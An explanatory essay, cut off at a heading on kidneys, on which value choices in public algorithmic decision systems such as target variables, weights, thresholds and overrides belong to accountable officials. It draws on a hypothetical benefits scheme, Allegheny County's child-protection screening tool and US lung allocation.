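# Which decisions in public AI systems should remain with human judgement

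## The choices inside a public AI system and who can make them

Every year governments decide millions of individual cases, such as who receives a benefit, how much tax someone owes, and which family gets a visit from a social worker. Software now takes part in many of these decisions and makes some alone. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that in the Netherlands in 2014, computers decided 77% of child benefit applications without an official and settled about 90% of the country's 11 million yearly tax returns. Some of this software applies rules that programmers wrote, and some uses machine learning to work out rules from records of past cases.

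Both kinds contain choices about policy. Someone decides what counts as a risk, how many blameless people the agency may bother to find one wrong payment, and who may overrule the result. Often it is a designer, meaning anyone who specifies or builds the system, such as an engineer, data scientist, vendor or consultant, inside or outside government. Whether a designer should decide depends on the choice, so it helps to consider each one separately.

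### From statute to letter

In an invented case, a parliament passes a law giving low-income tenants a rent supplement. The benefits agency must pay everyone who qualifies, and it may take "reasonable steps" against incorrect payments. It receives 100,000 claims a year. Past audits suggest that about 4,000 of them lead to an overpayment, and the agency has enough investigators to check 5,000 files. It commissions a system to pick the files.

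The words "reasonable steps" leave the purpose open. The agency might want to recover money, catch deliberate fraud, or help tenants correct mistakes before a debt builds up. It could also search the same records for people who receive too little. These aims lead to different systems, and no one can rank them from data alone.

Next the designers need a target variable, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict and that stands in for what the agency cares about. An agency that cares about fraud may have no column for fraud in its records, only one for "overpayment above 500 euros, established after investigation". That column mixes lies with misread forms and the agency's own mistakes, and it covers only people whom someone chose to investigate. A statistician can test whether the column is complete, but no statistical test can decide whether a misread form should count as the same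 event as a lie.

The choice of data divides in the same way. A test can show whether adding a tenant's postcode improves the predictions, but not whether the agency may treat people differently because of where they live. The next choice is the statistical method, which is about the closest the process comes to pure engineering. The result is a risk score, a number or band that ranks cases by the predicted chance of the target variable.

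The agency would rather recover large sums than small ones, so the designers combine two numbers, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

priority = 0.7 × risk score + 0.3 × sum at stake

The 0.7 and the 0.3 are weights, which set how much each aim counts in the combined score. Tenant A has a risk score of 80 and a small sum at stake, 10, which gives a priority of 59. Tenant B has a risk score of 50 and a large sum, 90, which gives 62, so B comes first. If the weights are changed to 0.9 and 0.1, A gets 73 and B gets 54, so A comes first even though nothing about either tenant has changed.

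Then someone sets the threshold, the score at which the agency treats a case differently. Suppose that with the original weights, a threshold of 70 flags 5,000 claims, of which 1,500 contain an overpayment. The other 3,500 are false positives, or cases flagged wrongly. The system also misses 2,500 overpayments, which are false negatives. Lowering the threshold to 60 flags 15,000 claims and catches 2,800 overpayments. That catches 1,300 more overpayments but wrongly puts 8,700 more tenants under suspicion, nearly seven for each extra overpayment found. The agency would also need three times as many investigators or a much cheaper kind of check. The designers can calculate all of these figures, but deciding whether seven to one is acceptable requires a judgement, which should arguably be someone else's.

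The agency may want to rule some things out altogether. It might forbid any use of nationality, and forbid stopping a payment before an official has read the file. These are non-negotiable constraints, which no gain in accuracy, speed or cost can justify breaking. They differ from weights, which always let a big enough gain on one side make up for a loss on the other. The agency must also decide on the override, a person's power to replace the system's result in an individual case. An official might be free to clear a flagged tenant, or have to justify it in writing to a superior, or have no such power.

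Tenant B receives a letter saying that the agency is reviewing the claim and wants bank statements within fourteen days. Nearly everything that explains why B got this letter and A did not was a design-stage choice, one that someone made when specifying or building the system, before it handled any real cases. The remaining choice is how to change the system once it is in use. Rents will rise and the claim form will change, so somebody needs the authority to move the threshold, retrain the model or switch it off. If nobody considers who that should be, the maintenance contract may well give that authority to the vendor.

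| Choice | What technical work can settle | What it leaves open | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Very little | Whether to pursue money, fraud or mistakes | Value |
| Target variable | Whether the records are complete and reliable | Whether a mistake counts the same as a lie | Both |
| Data | Which records improve prediction | Which records the agency may fairly use | Both |
| Statistical method | Which method predicts best on unseen cases | Usually little | Mainly technical |
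| Weights | How the ranking shifts when they change | How much each aim should count | Value |
| Threshold | How many errors of each kind a setting produces | Which mix of errors is acceptable | Both |
| Constraints | Whether the system obeys them | What they should be | Value |
| Override | How often officials use it, and with what result | Who holds it, and what using it costs them | Both |
| Authority to change the system | Whether performance has slipped | Who may act on that | Value |

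The choices marked "both" cause most of the problems. A data scientist who picks the only usable column in the database is making a technical choice, but is also defining wrongdoing for 100,000 people and may not notice.

### Where the discretion went

Before computers, whoever handled the file had to decide many of the open questions in that table. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) is the classic account of this work. It covers schools, police and welfare departments, lower courts and other agencies whose workers meet the public and have wide discretion over benefits and penalties. Discretion is the freedom the law gives an official to choose between several permissible decisions. Lipsky argued that these workers' decisions, routines and ways of coping with pressure "effectively become the public policies they carry out". He also saw a contradiction in the job, because the public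 expects officials to respond to the individual while the workload forces them to process people in bulk.

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) examines how computers changed this arrangement. Its main case is the Dutch student grant. Officials once judged whether an applicant was gifted enough and poor enough. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

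Computers came in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. But automating one step forces an organisation to standardise the step before it, so officials had less and less room for judgement. By the early 1980s they mostly pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. A 1986 act specified the assessment in such detail that form processors could replace the officials, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. Once applicants began to enter their own data, the form processors started to disappear too. That left a system-level bureaucracy, whose staff build, link and maintain systems and rarely see a case.

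Automation brought real gains, because decisions were no longer influenced by officials looking out of the window to see who had a car. It also brought losses. In the paper's second case, traffic fines, a public prosecutor could once reduce a speeding fine if the driver showed convincingly that a road sign had been missing. Under the automated scheme that began in 1990, the law no longer allowed this.

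The discretion had moved to programmers, system designers and legal staff, who had to decide what a vague term in the act meant, which definition to use, and how to connect one agency's records to another's. In one case, designers turned the rules on student travel expenses into an algorithm, and the administrative court later rejected their reading. Bovens and Zouridis treat this as a new constitutional problem. A court can correct a prejudiced official who misapplies a general rule to one person, but a designer who fixes the meaning of a term for every student in the country is doing something much closer to legislating, so the problem becomes one of political control. They therefore argue that parliament should be able to check the digital version of its rules, that agencies should publish their decision trees, and that hardship clauses should let people raise circumstances the algorithm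 leaves out.

The argument is about large "decision factories" such as tax and benefit offices, and the authors leave open whether it applies to teaching, nursing or policing. It fits laws with an if/then structure much better than laws that list interests for an official to weigh. In their later review, Zouridis and colleagues report studies in which inspectors kept some of their freedom by acting strategically, and one in which the researchers concluded that computers had hidden front-line discretion rather than moved it. They also think the engineers' discretion has grown since 2000 and that data analysts have joined them.

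### From a value to a design requirement

One response to designers holding this much power is to give them a better method for using it. Batya Friedman and colleagues have developed one such method, value sensitive design, since the 1980s, originally for the study of how people interact with computers. Designers who follow it first identify everyone a technology affects, including people who never use it. They then work out which values are at stake and apply them throughout the design. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, explains that this and similar methods rest on the premise that technology is never neutral, because its design makes some uses easy and others hard.

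A word like "privacy" is too abstract for an engineer to build from. In *Translating Values into Design Requirements*, van de Poel (2013) proposed a values hierarchy with three levels. Values are at the top, followed by norms, which express what respecting a value means in a given setting, and then design requirements, which an engineer can build and test. In the health app example from his later chapter, the design depends on what privacy means. If it means control over one's own information, the norm is that users decide who sees what, and the app needs a record of each user's permissions and a screen for changing them. If it means secrecy, the app should collect as little information as possible and delete it after a while.

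An agency can also read the chain from the bottom up by asking what each requirement is for. A threshold of 60, for example, is meant to find more overpayments, which in turn is meant to protect public money. An agency that did this for every setting would at least know what the system it had bought was meant to do.

The steps require judgement, though. *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from the European farm-technology project IoF2020, describes the relation between the layers as translation rather than deduction. Values also conflict, and Van de Poel lists several ways to handle this. Two of them match items in the table above, and choosing between them is already a value choice. Designers can put the values on one scale and look for the best total, which requires weights. Or they can set a minimum for each value and accept any design that meets them all, which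 is closer to working with constraints.

For government, a bigger gap is that the hierarchy starts from a value but has no rule about who chooses it. A vendor could start from "protect public money" and a tenants' association from "nobody loses a home by mistake". Each could build a complete hierarchy, and they would arrive at different thresholds. Van de Poel wants collective moral deliberation rather than a decision by designers or their clients, and he warns that a negotiated compromise may reflect the views of whoever has the most power. He adds that people can agree on a value and still disagree about how much it counts, what it means and what it requires in a given case.

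A company can end such an argument by deciding what to sell, and a customer who dislikes the decision can shop elsewhere. A claimant cannot take her claim to another state, so the right to choose has to come from outside the method. In public administration, it comes from statutes, elections and the procedures agencies must follow when they make policy.

### Buying a system as a way of making policy

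Those procedures are easy to bypass by accident. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, explain how this happens in the United States. A federal agency that wants to adopt a binding new rule normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments and give reasons that a court can review. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts agency management and contracts from that process, and agencies buy software by contract. Purchasing has its own elaborate rules, but they protect price, competition and fair bidding, and generally only a losing bidder can go to court over them. So when a purchased product has a threshold built in, nobody outside the deal has had a chance to object to it, and quite possibly nobody at the agency knows what it is.

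Mulligan and Bamberger's clearest example of a hidden choice dates from 2002, when the US Department of Agriculture ran a system that searched food stamp transactions for signs of fraud by shops. Based on its results, the department barred several grocers who served mostly Muslim East African communities. The suspicious signs included large purchases minutes apart and totals in even dollars. Florangela Davila, a reporter, found ordinary explanations for these patterns. The women often shopped in groups of two or three, and many families lacked transport, so they bought a lot at once, sometimes a whole goat for $150. They also ordered meat by the dollar rather than by the pound. Mulligan and Bamberger think the mistake was to assume that fraud looks the same in every community. They consider the choice between one model for all shops and several models for different groups a policy decision.

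The face-matching service Amazon Rekognition came with a default confidence threshold of 80%, although Amazon's own documentation recommended 99% or more for many police uses. When researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union tested the service at the default setting, it falsely matched 28 members of Congress with people in a database of arrests. If a police department leaves the default unchanged, no one in the department has decided how much risk of false matches to accept.

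Mulligan and Bamberger would also dispute the one row in the table marked "mainly technical". PredPol, a product that forecasts where crimes will happen, borrowed its model from the study of earthquakes and treats some crimes as aftershocks of earlier ones. Police departments that acquired the software also acquired this theory of crime. The objection is fair when a method carries assumptions about people from one field into another, but it is much weaker when the question is which of two standard techniques predicts better on the same data.

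To show how common the problem is, they cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent open-records requests about six programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction could supply the algorithm and details of how it was developed. Some agencies probably withheld information because it was a trade secret, not because they lacked it, but most did not even have a record of what problem the model was supposed to solve.

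Part of the remedy is institutional: expert teams inside government, impact assessments, and public prototypes that people can try. The other part is what Mulligan and Bamberger call contestable design. A contestable system shows staff the settings that involve value judgements and lets them question and adjust those settings during use. A face-matching tool, for example, would display its confidence threshold and would have no default, so the agency would have to set one. They cite HunchLab, another policing product, which lets each community decide how much more weight to give a murder than a burglary. They prefer contestable design to explanations, which people can only read, and to appeals, which happen outside the system and after the event.

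Contestable design makes people aware of the choice, but it is less help in deciding who has the authority to make it. If staff in one benefits office can use a slider to set the threshold at 60 and staff in the next can set it at 70, the uneven treatment Lipsky described returns. A rule still has to set out who may choose the threshold and for whom.

### The comparison with human officials

Two American legal scholars, Coglianese and Lai (2022), think arguments against automated systems usually overlook the failings of human decision-makers. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, they point out that officials get tired, forget things, and look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. Groups often magnify the biases of their members. Criminal sentences vary with the defendant's race, and the outcome of a disability claim depends markedly on which official handles it. Nobody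 can directly observe how an official reaches a decision, so the complaint that algorithms are black boxes applies to people too. Correcting an error in one algorithm may also be easier than retraining a large staff. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022), they say the question is whether human or digital algorithms will work better.

One study estimates that machine learning in bail decisions could cut jailing by up to 42% with no rise in crime. Another estimates that it could help environmental inspectors find as many as 600% more water polluters. Both figures are projections, and a live programme may do worse, but the estimated improvements are large.

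The point holds for the rent supplement too. Suppose investigators who choose 5,000 files by experience find 600 overpayments. The model finds 1,500 in the same number of files. Going back to hand-picking would mean 900 fewer overpayments found and 900 more blameless tenants investigated. Anyone who objects to the model's 3,500 false positives has to weigh them against the 4,400 from hand-picking.

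The comparison cannot determine which goal to measure. The model beats the investigators at finding overpayments above 500 euros. The result might be different if parliament cared about deliberate fraud or about tenants who receive too little, but no one measured either. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) believe that algorithms generally outperform people, but in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* they specify that the decisions are better "in furtherance of a specified goal". Solove and Matsumi (2024) worry that adding a machine draws attention away from problems in the underlying decision.

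Coglianese and Lai largely accept this. One of their preconditions for automation is a goal precise enough to write as mathematics, with every trade-off between values stated exactly. They add that agencies need "sufficient statutory direction and social input" to define those trade-offs. They also count this precision as a democratic advantage. A designer has to state the balance between accuracy and fairness as a number that other people can dispute, whereas an official can leave it vague.

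Coglianese and Lai therefore disagree with Mulligan and Bamberger less than it first appears. Both pairs want public direction for value trade-offs, but they differ on how far existing law and ordinary care will secure it. Coglianese and Lai see no intrinsic legal barrier to automation and expect American courts to defer to agencies that act responsibly. Mulligan and Bamberger think that buying systems in the usual way already falls short of the reasoned decision-making the law demands. Those open-records requests suggest that agencies could not be assumed to act responsibly in 2019.

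### Designing a system, deciding a case, managing what runs

A design-stage choice works like a general rule. It covers every future case, and whoever makes it has no particular person in mind. Such rules are consistent, but they fit some cases badly. *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?* (Bell, 2021) gives the example of a 1960 American aviation rule that grounded airline pilots at sixty because of the risk of heart attacks, although many pilots over sixty had a lower risk than many younger ones. Bell expects machine learning to reduce the number of such cases, since a model can take far more factors into account than a written rule. Some will remain, because some circumstances are unforeseen or impossible to quantify.

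Choices about a single case belong to the official who decides it. Tenant B's income may have jumped in March only because an employer finally paid three months of back wages, which an official can see by reading the file. Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis (2021), in *Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government*, argue for more human control where the relevant facts are unstructured or unknown in advance, where it is unclear which law applies, and where someone must balance competing rights and interests. Even where officials use an override well (Bell doubts that overrides improve results), it changes only the case in hand. If officials clear 3,500 wrongly flagged tenants but the threshold stays the same, about as many will get the letter next year.

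In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) uses the term "oversight fallacy" to describe relying on a final reviewer for accountability when the decisive judgements were made earlier. He separates administrative errors, such as poor calibration or badly chosen data, from political errors, where nobody with the authority to approve a trade-off did so. In his scheme, legislatures and regulators set prohibitions and due process requirements, city leaders and agencies turn these into operating policy, and vendors must show that their product complies before they win a contract. His main illustration is a hypothetical city, so this is a structural argument, not a finding about how any real division of labour performs.

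Even with good design and careful casework, a system can develop problems over time. A model trained on last year's claims can become less accurate when the economy changes. Values also shift, which is partly why van de Poel recommends continued monitoring. In managerial monitoring, the responsible agency keeps checking how a deployed system behaves and has the authority to change or stop it. Many senior officials are unfamiliar with this job. Bell suspects that an agency that replaces its line officials with an algorithm has swapped one management problem for another, because its leaders must now direct data specialists whose work they may understand even less.

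Suppose the manager of the rent supplement notices that only 20% of flagged claims now contain an overpayment, down from 30%. If the cause is stale data, retraining the model on the same target is routine maintenance. But the manager could also keep yearly recoveries up by lowering the threshold, which would take an afternoon and send letters to thousands more tenants. Lowering the threshold changes the policy for every claimant, so it requires the same authority as setting the original one.

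## Defining risk and setting the threshold: child protection screening in Allegheny County

A mistaken flag is more serious in child protection than in the rent supplement system, where the tenant has to find some bank statements. A social worker visits the family, and the visit could end with a child in foster care. Failing to flag a family can leave a child in danger. Since August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a predictive model, to help choose which families to investigate. The county has published long technical reports on the tool and given data to outside researchers, including hostile ones, so the reasons behind the tool's target variable and threshold are unusually easy to examine.

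### From a phone call to a score

Teachers, neighbours and relatives phone a hotline when they are worried about a child. If a report alleges abuse or severe neglect, state law requires the county to start an investigation within 24 hours, whatever a model predicts. About 17% of reports in 2015 were of this kind. The rest concern matters such as less severe neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. The law lets the county decide whether to investigate these reports, and the tool is used only for them.

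Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes the next steps. A call screener checks the caller's account, lists the people in the household and matches their names against a data warehouse that links county records, including those on child welfare, jail, juvenile probation and mental health services. For each child, the tool estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. It converts that probability into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers 5% of the children in the data behind the model, so a score of 20 puts a child in the top 5%. The screener sees only the highest score among the children in the household.

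If the highest score is 18 or more and there is a child under 16, the screener sees "high-risk protocol" instead of a score, and the decision defaults to an investigation. If the highest score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the screener sees "low-risk protocol", and the default is to take no further action. Supervisors can override both defaults, and the department says they do so regularly. In all other cases the screener and supervisor decide for themselves, using the score alongside what the caller said. The office makes more than 80 of these decisions a day. The investigator who then visits the family never sees the score, so the score cannot directly influence the later decision about removal.

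### Removal as a stand-in for harm

The county wants to know which children will come to harm, but it has no record of which children do. The developers, a team under the economist Rhema Vaithianathan, considered possible substitutes in the county's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017). Deaths and near-deaths are objective, but in almost five years of data only 21 children died or nearly died after an earlier report. Official findings of maltreatment meant little for the kind of report the tool handles. That left two events that the child protection system itself produces: another call about the same child and a placement in foster care.

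The first version of the tool, which ran until November 2018, used two models. One predicted a repeat call about a child whom the county had not investigated, the other predicted foster care for a child whom it had, and the screener saw the higher score. The developers then dropped the repeat-call model. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) explains that parents in custody disputes often generate many calls, so a high score could reflect a bitter separation. Black children are also most over-represented at the call stage, and a check against hospital injuries suggested that the repeat-call scores added nothing. Later versions predict only foster care.

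Removal is a closer measure of harm, but it is still an official decision. A child can suffer for years without anyone reporting it, and a court can remove a child who would have been safe at home with some help. To measure the underlying danger, the developers would have needed a group of reported children whom the county left alone for two years, which nobody would allow. In the real data, the county had investigated about half of the reported children. If caseworkers had been quicker to remove children from poor families than children in equal danger from other families, a model trained on their decisions would reproduce that pattern and still score well for accuracy.

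To address this worry, the developers compared the scores with hospital records. Under the first version, 3.14% of children who scored 20 had a hospital visit for a physical assault, against 0.18% of those who scored 1. Under the second, the odds of a visit for an abusive injury were 1.46 times as high after a high-risk report as after other reports. This is decent evidence that the score tracks real injuries and not only official habits, but the link was weaker for Black children (odds ratio 1.23) than for others (1.60). As a placebo test, the developers also checked whether the score predicted cancer, which it should not, and found no strong link overall. But for children who were not Black, the odds ratio for cancer was 1.68, higher than the ratio for abusive injury, so the placebo test is less reassuring than the developers suggest.

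In October 2026 the county's public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, described the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". Another county page refers to future out-of-home placement, which matches the technical reports. A screener who takes an 18 to mean a high chance of harm is therefore inferring more than the model can support.

### Which records count, and which child

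Besides choosing the target, the developers had to decide which of about 800 variables to use. In a footnote, they called one of their cut-offs for keeping a variable "rather arbitrary". Marissa Gerchick and colleagues start from that footnote in *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), an audit for the American Civil Liberties Union, and treat such choices as policy. They obtained the county's data and the model's weights, then retrained the model with some of the choices reversed. Most of their results concern a version of the model used in 2021.

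In their most telling test, the auditors left out the juvenile probation records, which flagged 27% of households with a Black member and 9% of other households. The model's AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen child who later entered foster care has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who did not, and guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was also 0.737 when the auditors left out every variable that records whether someone has *ever* been in the county jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for certain benefits. A family cannot change variables like these, however long ago the event was.

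Mental health records raised a similar problem. Some people in the data differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had a history with public behavioural health services, and scores were up to three points higher for those where the perpetrator did. The data would probably contain no such record for a parent who pays for a private therapist.

The auditors also questioned the household score. They gave the example of a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, who score 5, 10 and 18. The report concerns the five-year-old, but the screener sees "high-risk protocol" because of the oldest child's score. When the auditors scored each child separately, the distributions for Black and other families were similar except at the very top and bottom. Under the household rule, 33% of Black households were labelled high risk, compared with 20% of other households, and family size did not explain the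 gap. The developers had measured the tool's accuracy for each child, although the office uses one result per household. When the auditors tested it by household, the tool did worse on some measures.

The developers' reports contain a partial answer. County staff must assess every child in the household anyway, and the label "victim" is somewhat arbitrary in the records, so a score for the named victim alone could miss a sibling in danger. That is a good reason to calculate three scores, but a weaker reason to show the screener only one. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in another county, describes a similar choice in a tool from the same developers, where the screen lists every child's score but displays the highest most prominently.

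The county did not respond when the ACLU asked it for comment twice in early 2023. Its 2024 paper answers critics in general by comparing the tool with what came before. Without the tool, the department says, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. Comparing the tool with unaided officials is right, as Coglianese and Lai would insist, but these figures are partly circular because the model determines which cases count as high risk.

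Ethics reviewers commissioned by the county went further and saw "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure", as Pandey and Saxena (2026) note in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*. The ACLU's retraining undercuts that argument. Accuracy gives almost no reason to choose between a model at 0.739 and one at 0.737, so someone has to decide what it is fair to hold against a family.

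### How bad is each mistake?

The developers described the threshold for acting on a risk as "admittedly normative and context-specific". A short calculation isolates the normative part.

Let p be the probability that a child will come to serious harm unless the county investigates. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, here a needless investigation, and C_FN the cost of a false negative, a child in danger whom the county passes over. If the county investigates, the chance that it does so needlessly is 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Investigating is better when

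p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives p × (C_FP + C_FN) > C_FP, and so

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad a missed case is relative to a needless investigation. If a missed case is nine times as bad, the threshold is 1/10, or 0.10. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 1/5, or 0.20.

If 100 families each have a probability of 0.15, investigating them all means about 85 needless investigations, and investigating none means missing about 15 children. If a missed child counts nine times as much as a needless investigation, the 15 missed children weigh as much as 135 needless investigations, so the county should investigate. If a missed child counts only four times as much, they weigh as much as 60, and the county should not investigate, even though the families and the predictions are the same.

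Research can estimate how often an investigation disrupts a home or leaves a family with a stigma, and how often a missed case ends in injury. Those estimates don't settle how many disrupted homes are as bad as one injured child, which is a moral judgement like the one about the mix of errors in the rent supplement.

The ratio also depends on what the agency does after it flags someone. *AI Mismatches* (2025) compares the screening tool with Hello Baby, another of the county's models, which uses similar records to offer families early support. A family can usually decline an offer it doesn't need, so a false positive does little harm and the threshold can be low. The threshold for triggering an investigation should be higher.

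The formula simplifies the real decision by assuming that an investigation always prevents the harm. If investigations work only half the time, a ratio of nine to one falls to 4.5 to one and the threshold rises to about 0.18. The formula also requires the probability of harm, but the tool gives the probability of removal.

Even so, it can be worked backwards to see what a cut-off implies. A score of 18 marks the top 15% of children's scores. According to the developers' first report, 30% of the riskiest 15% entered foster care within two years, as did 27% of the riskiest 21%. Children in the second group but not the first therefore had a rate of about 20%, allowing for rounding. A cut-off at about that point treats a missed removal as roughly four times as bad as a needless investigation. This estimate is rough, because the cut-off sets a default and staff investigate many families below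 it. But the county could have published a ratio like this and let people dispute it.

### Ranking when staff run short

The formula leaves out the number of investigators, which may matter more in practice than any ratio. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that screeners sent about 45% of reports for investigation both before and after the tool was introduced. It suggests the likely reason is that the agency investigates as many cases as its resources allow. If the number of investigations is fixed, a model can change only which families are investigated.

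Suppose county leaders decide to weigh a missed child nine times as heavily as a needless investigation, which puts the threshold at 0.10. Each week 300 reports come in above that threshold, but there are only enough investigators for 200. The investigators start with the highest-risk family and reach their limit at a probability of 0.16. The effective ratio is now 0.84 / 0.16, or about five to one. Whoever set the staffing budget has, probably without knowing it, nearly halved the weight given to a missed child relative to a needless investigation.

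Spare capacity is also not a reason to investigate a family. If the county has enough investigators for 400 families, a policy of investigating as many as possible would include families below 0.10, for whom a visit does more harm than good by the county's own ratio.

Scarcity can also widen differences between groups. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, analyse a strict ranking in which an agency serves categories in order from the top until the budget runs out partway through one. People in that category have an equal chance of receiving what is left, and everyone below it gets nothing. They prove that the ratio between two groups' chances of being served can grow without limit as the budget shrinks, even if nobody discriminates within a category.

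Suppose two groups have 100 families each. The top risk band contains 20 families from group A and 10 from group B, and the next band contains 30 from each. With staff for 90 visits, the agency reaches 50% of group A and 40% of group B, so A's rate is 1.25 times B's. With staff for 30 visits, the rates are 20% and 10%, so A's rate is double B's. The gap is ten percentage points in both cases, so a manager who tracks only the gap would miss the change in the ratio. Moon and Guha are concerned with scarce benefits, where group B loses out, but when the agency is assigning investigations, group A may feel like the loser.

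### What workers did with the score

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some of its inputs, often by returning zero where a family had a history. For months, some of the scores screeners saw were wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues used this rare chance to test whether people notice bad predictions, since it would be unethical to set up such a test. They studied 11,802 reports on which staff had a real choice.

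Workers clearly paid attention to the tool. Among cases that met the rule for mandatory investigation, the investigation rate rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it. But they didn't follow it blindly. Among cases with displayed scores between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the others. They had the caller's account and could open the underlying records, which still held the correct history.

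Workers were less successful with false alarms. They investigated 57% of the cases that the screen labelled mandatory by mistake, which is lower than the 66% for all cases with that label but still more than half. Most of the errors were also small, and these screeners had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well. Much of the staff probably joined after the tool's launch ten years ago.

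A more recent study, *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026), used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The transcripts suggest that caseworkers ignored middling scores, noticed very high and very low ones, and seldom changed a decision to match the score. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm relied too much on the past and lacked context. If Allegheny's screeners behave similarly, the cut-offs for the two protocols matter much more than the difference between scores of 9 and 13.

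Studies of the tool's effect on racial disparities appear to conflict. Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared workers' decisions with what would have happened if they had always followed the algorithm. According to Pandey and Saxena, the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates of Black and white children, and the workers reduced it to 9%. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2024) credits the tool with narrowing the gap. It compares the gap before and after the tool's launch, using reports the tool didn't affect to account for other changes over the period. For the highest-risk reports, the gap in investigation rates fell from 10.6% to 1.8%. Two of the paper's three authors helped to build the tool.

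The county also commissioned an evaluation from Stanford University, which it summarises in *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023). The racial gap in investigations shrank by 32%, but the change was not statistically significant, and the period after the launch included the start of the pandemic. The study with the strongest design is a randomised trial of a similar tool in a Colorado county, where the gap in investigations fell by half.

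These results conflict less than they appear to, because Cheng and colleagues compare workers using the tool with the tool alone, while the other studies compare them with workers alone. Workers using the tool may well produce smaller racial gaps than either workers or the tool alone. That still doesn't answer the ACLU's complaint about household scoring. The fall from 10.6% to 1.8% is in the gap between Black and white children with similar scores. If the scoring rule puts more Black families in the top band, treating everyone in that band alike leaves that difference in place. Which gap the county should close depends on which definition of fairness it accepts.

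### Who changes the rules

The county was still using the tool in October 2026. Its latest published rules, from April 2024, differ from the earlier ones.

| Rules | Target variable | Default is to investigate | Default is not to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Repeat call or removal | Removal score of 18 or more | None |
| April 2019 | Removal | 18 or more, with a child aged 16 or younger | 10 or less, all children 12 or older |
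| April 2024 | Removal | 18 or more, with a child under 16 | 12 or less, all children 7 or older |

The term "mandatory" is slightly inaccurate, because supervisors have always been able to dismiss even the highest-scoring reports. The 2019 rules required them to justify this in writing. Under those rules, the high-risk default covered 24% of reports and the low-risk default covered 4%. The low-risk default has since become much broader. For example, screeners used to decide without a default how to handle a report about a family with an eight-year-old and a score of 12, but now the default is to dismiss it. The age limit may come from an older county rule that staff could not dismiss a report about a child aged six or younger without a visit, because most deaths and critical injuries occur in that age group.

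None of these changes to the protocols required a new model. The department says its leadership drove them, with input from frontline staff and its own data analysis. That is better than leaving them to a vendor, but it is still a small group to decide how many children to risk missing.

Pandey and Saxena examined eight official documents on the tool and found that the "external stakeholders" at the early meetings were agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. The documents do not list the families scored by the tool as participants. Other researchers later held discussion groups with 35 people, including parents, and most of the reactions were negative. The department wrote that the concerns "did not appear justified".

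That is a reasonable reply to some of the concerns. Participants feared that the tool would worsen racial bias, and the before-and-after studies are evidence against that. But they also said that the money would do more good if families received it directly, and that families should have more say in how the county uses such models. An evaluation of accuracy cannot show that they are wrong on either point. Parents who have gone through a needless investigation also know more than anyone else about the harm that C_FP represents. Officials who answer to voters should set the ratio, but without asking those parents first, they would lack much of the information they need.

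## Weighing one value against another in public: organ allocation in the United States

The American transplant system publishes the weights it gives to competing values, whereas Allegheny County never announced how many needless investigations it would accept to protect one child. When the system's lung allocation score came into use in March 2023, a candidate could receive up to 25 of 100 points for their risk of dying on the waiting list, and 20 for being under 18. Anyone could look up these weights and object to them, and many people have.

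Staff offer a donor's lungs to the first person on a list ranked by score and then work down it, so the weights in the score largely decide who gets a transplant. The score has no threshold like the one the county had to set.

### Who sets the weights

Congress created the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) in 1984 to run a national system for sharing organs from deceased donors. Its members include transplant hospitals and the regional procurement organisations that recover organs and offer them to patients. A federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees the network. Federal law requires the network to pursue both fairness and medical benefit, but it does not call for an exactly equal balance, as *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* (Alcorn, 2020) notes. The network therefore has to decide how much weight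 to give each.

Specialist committees, which include patient representatives, draft the rules for each organ. The public normally comments on a draft before the network's Board votes on it. Statisticians at a separate body, the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, simulate the effects of different rules. They can estimate how many more people would die waiting if the rules gave more weight to short journeys for organs. The committee and the Board decide whether the shorter journeys are worth the additional deaths.

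### Ten years on kidneys

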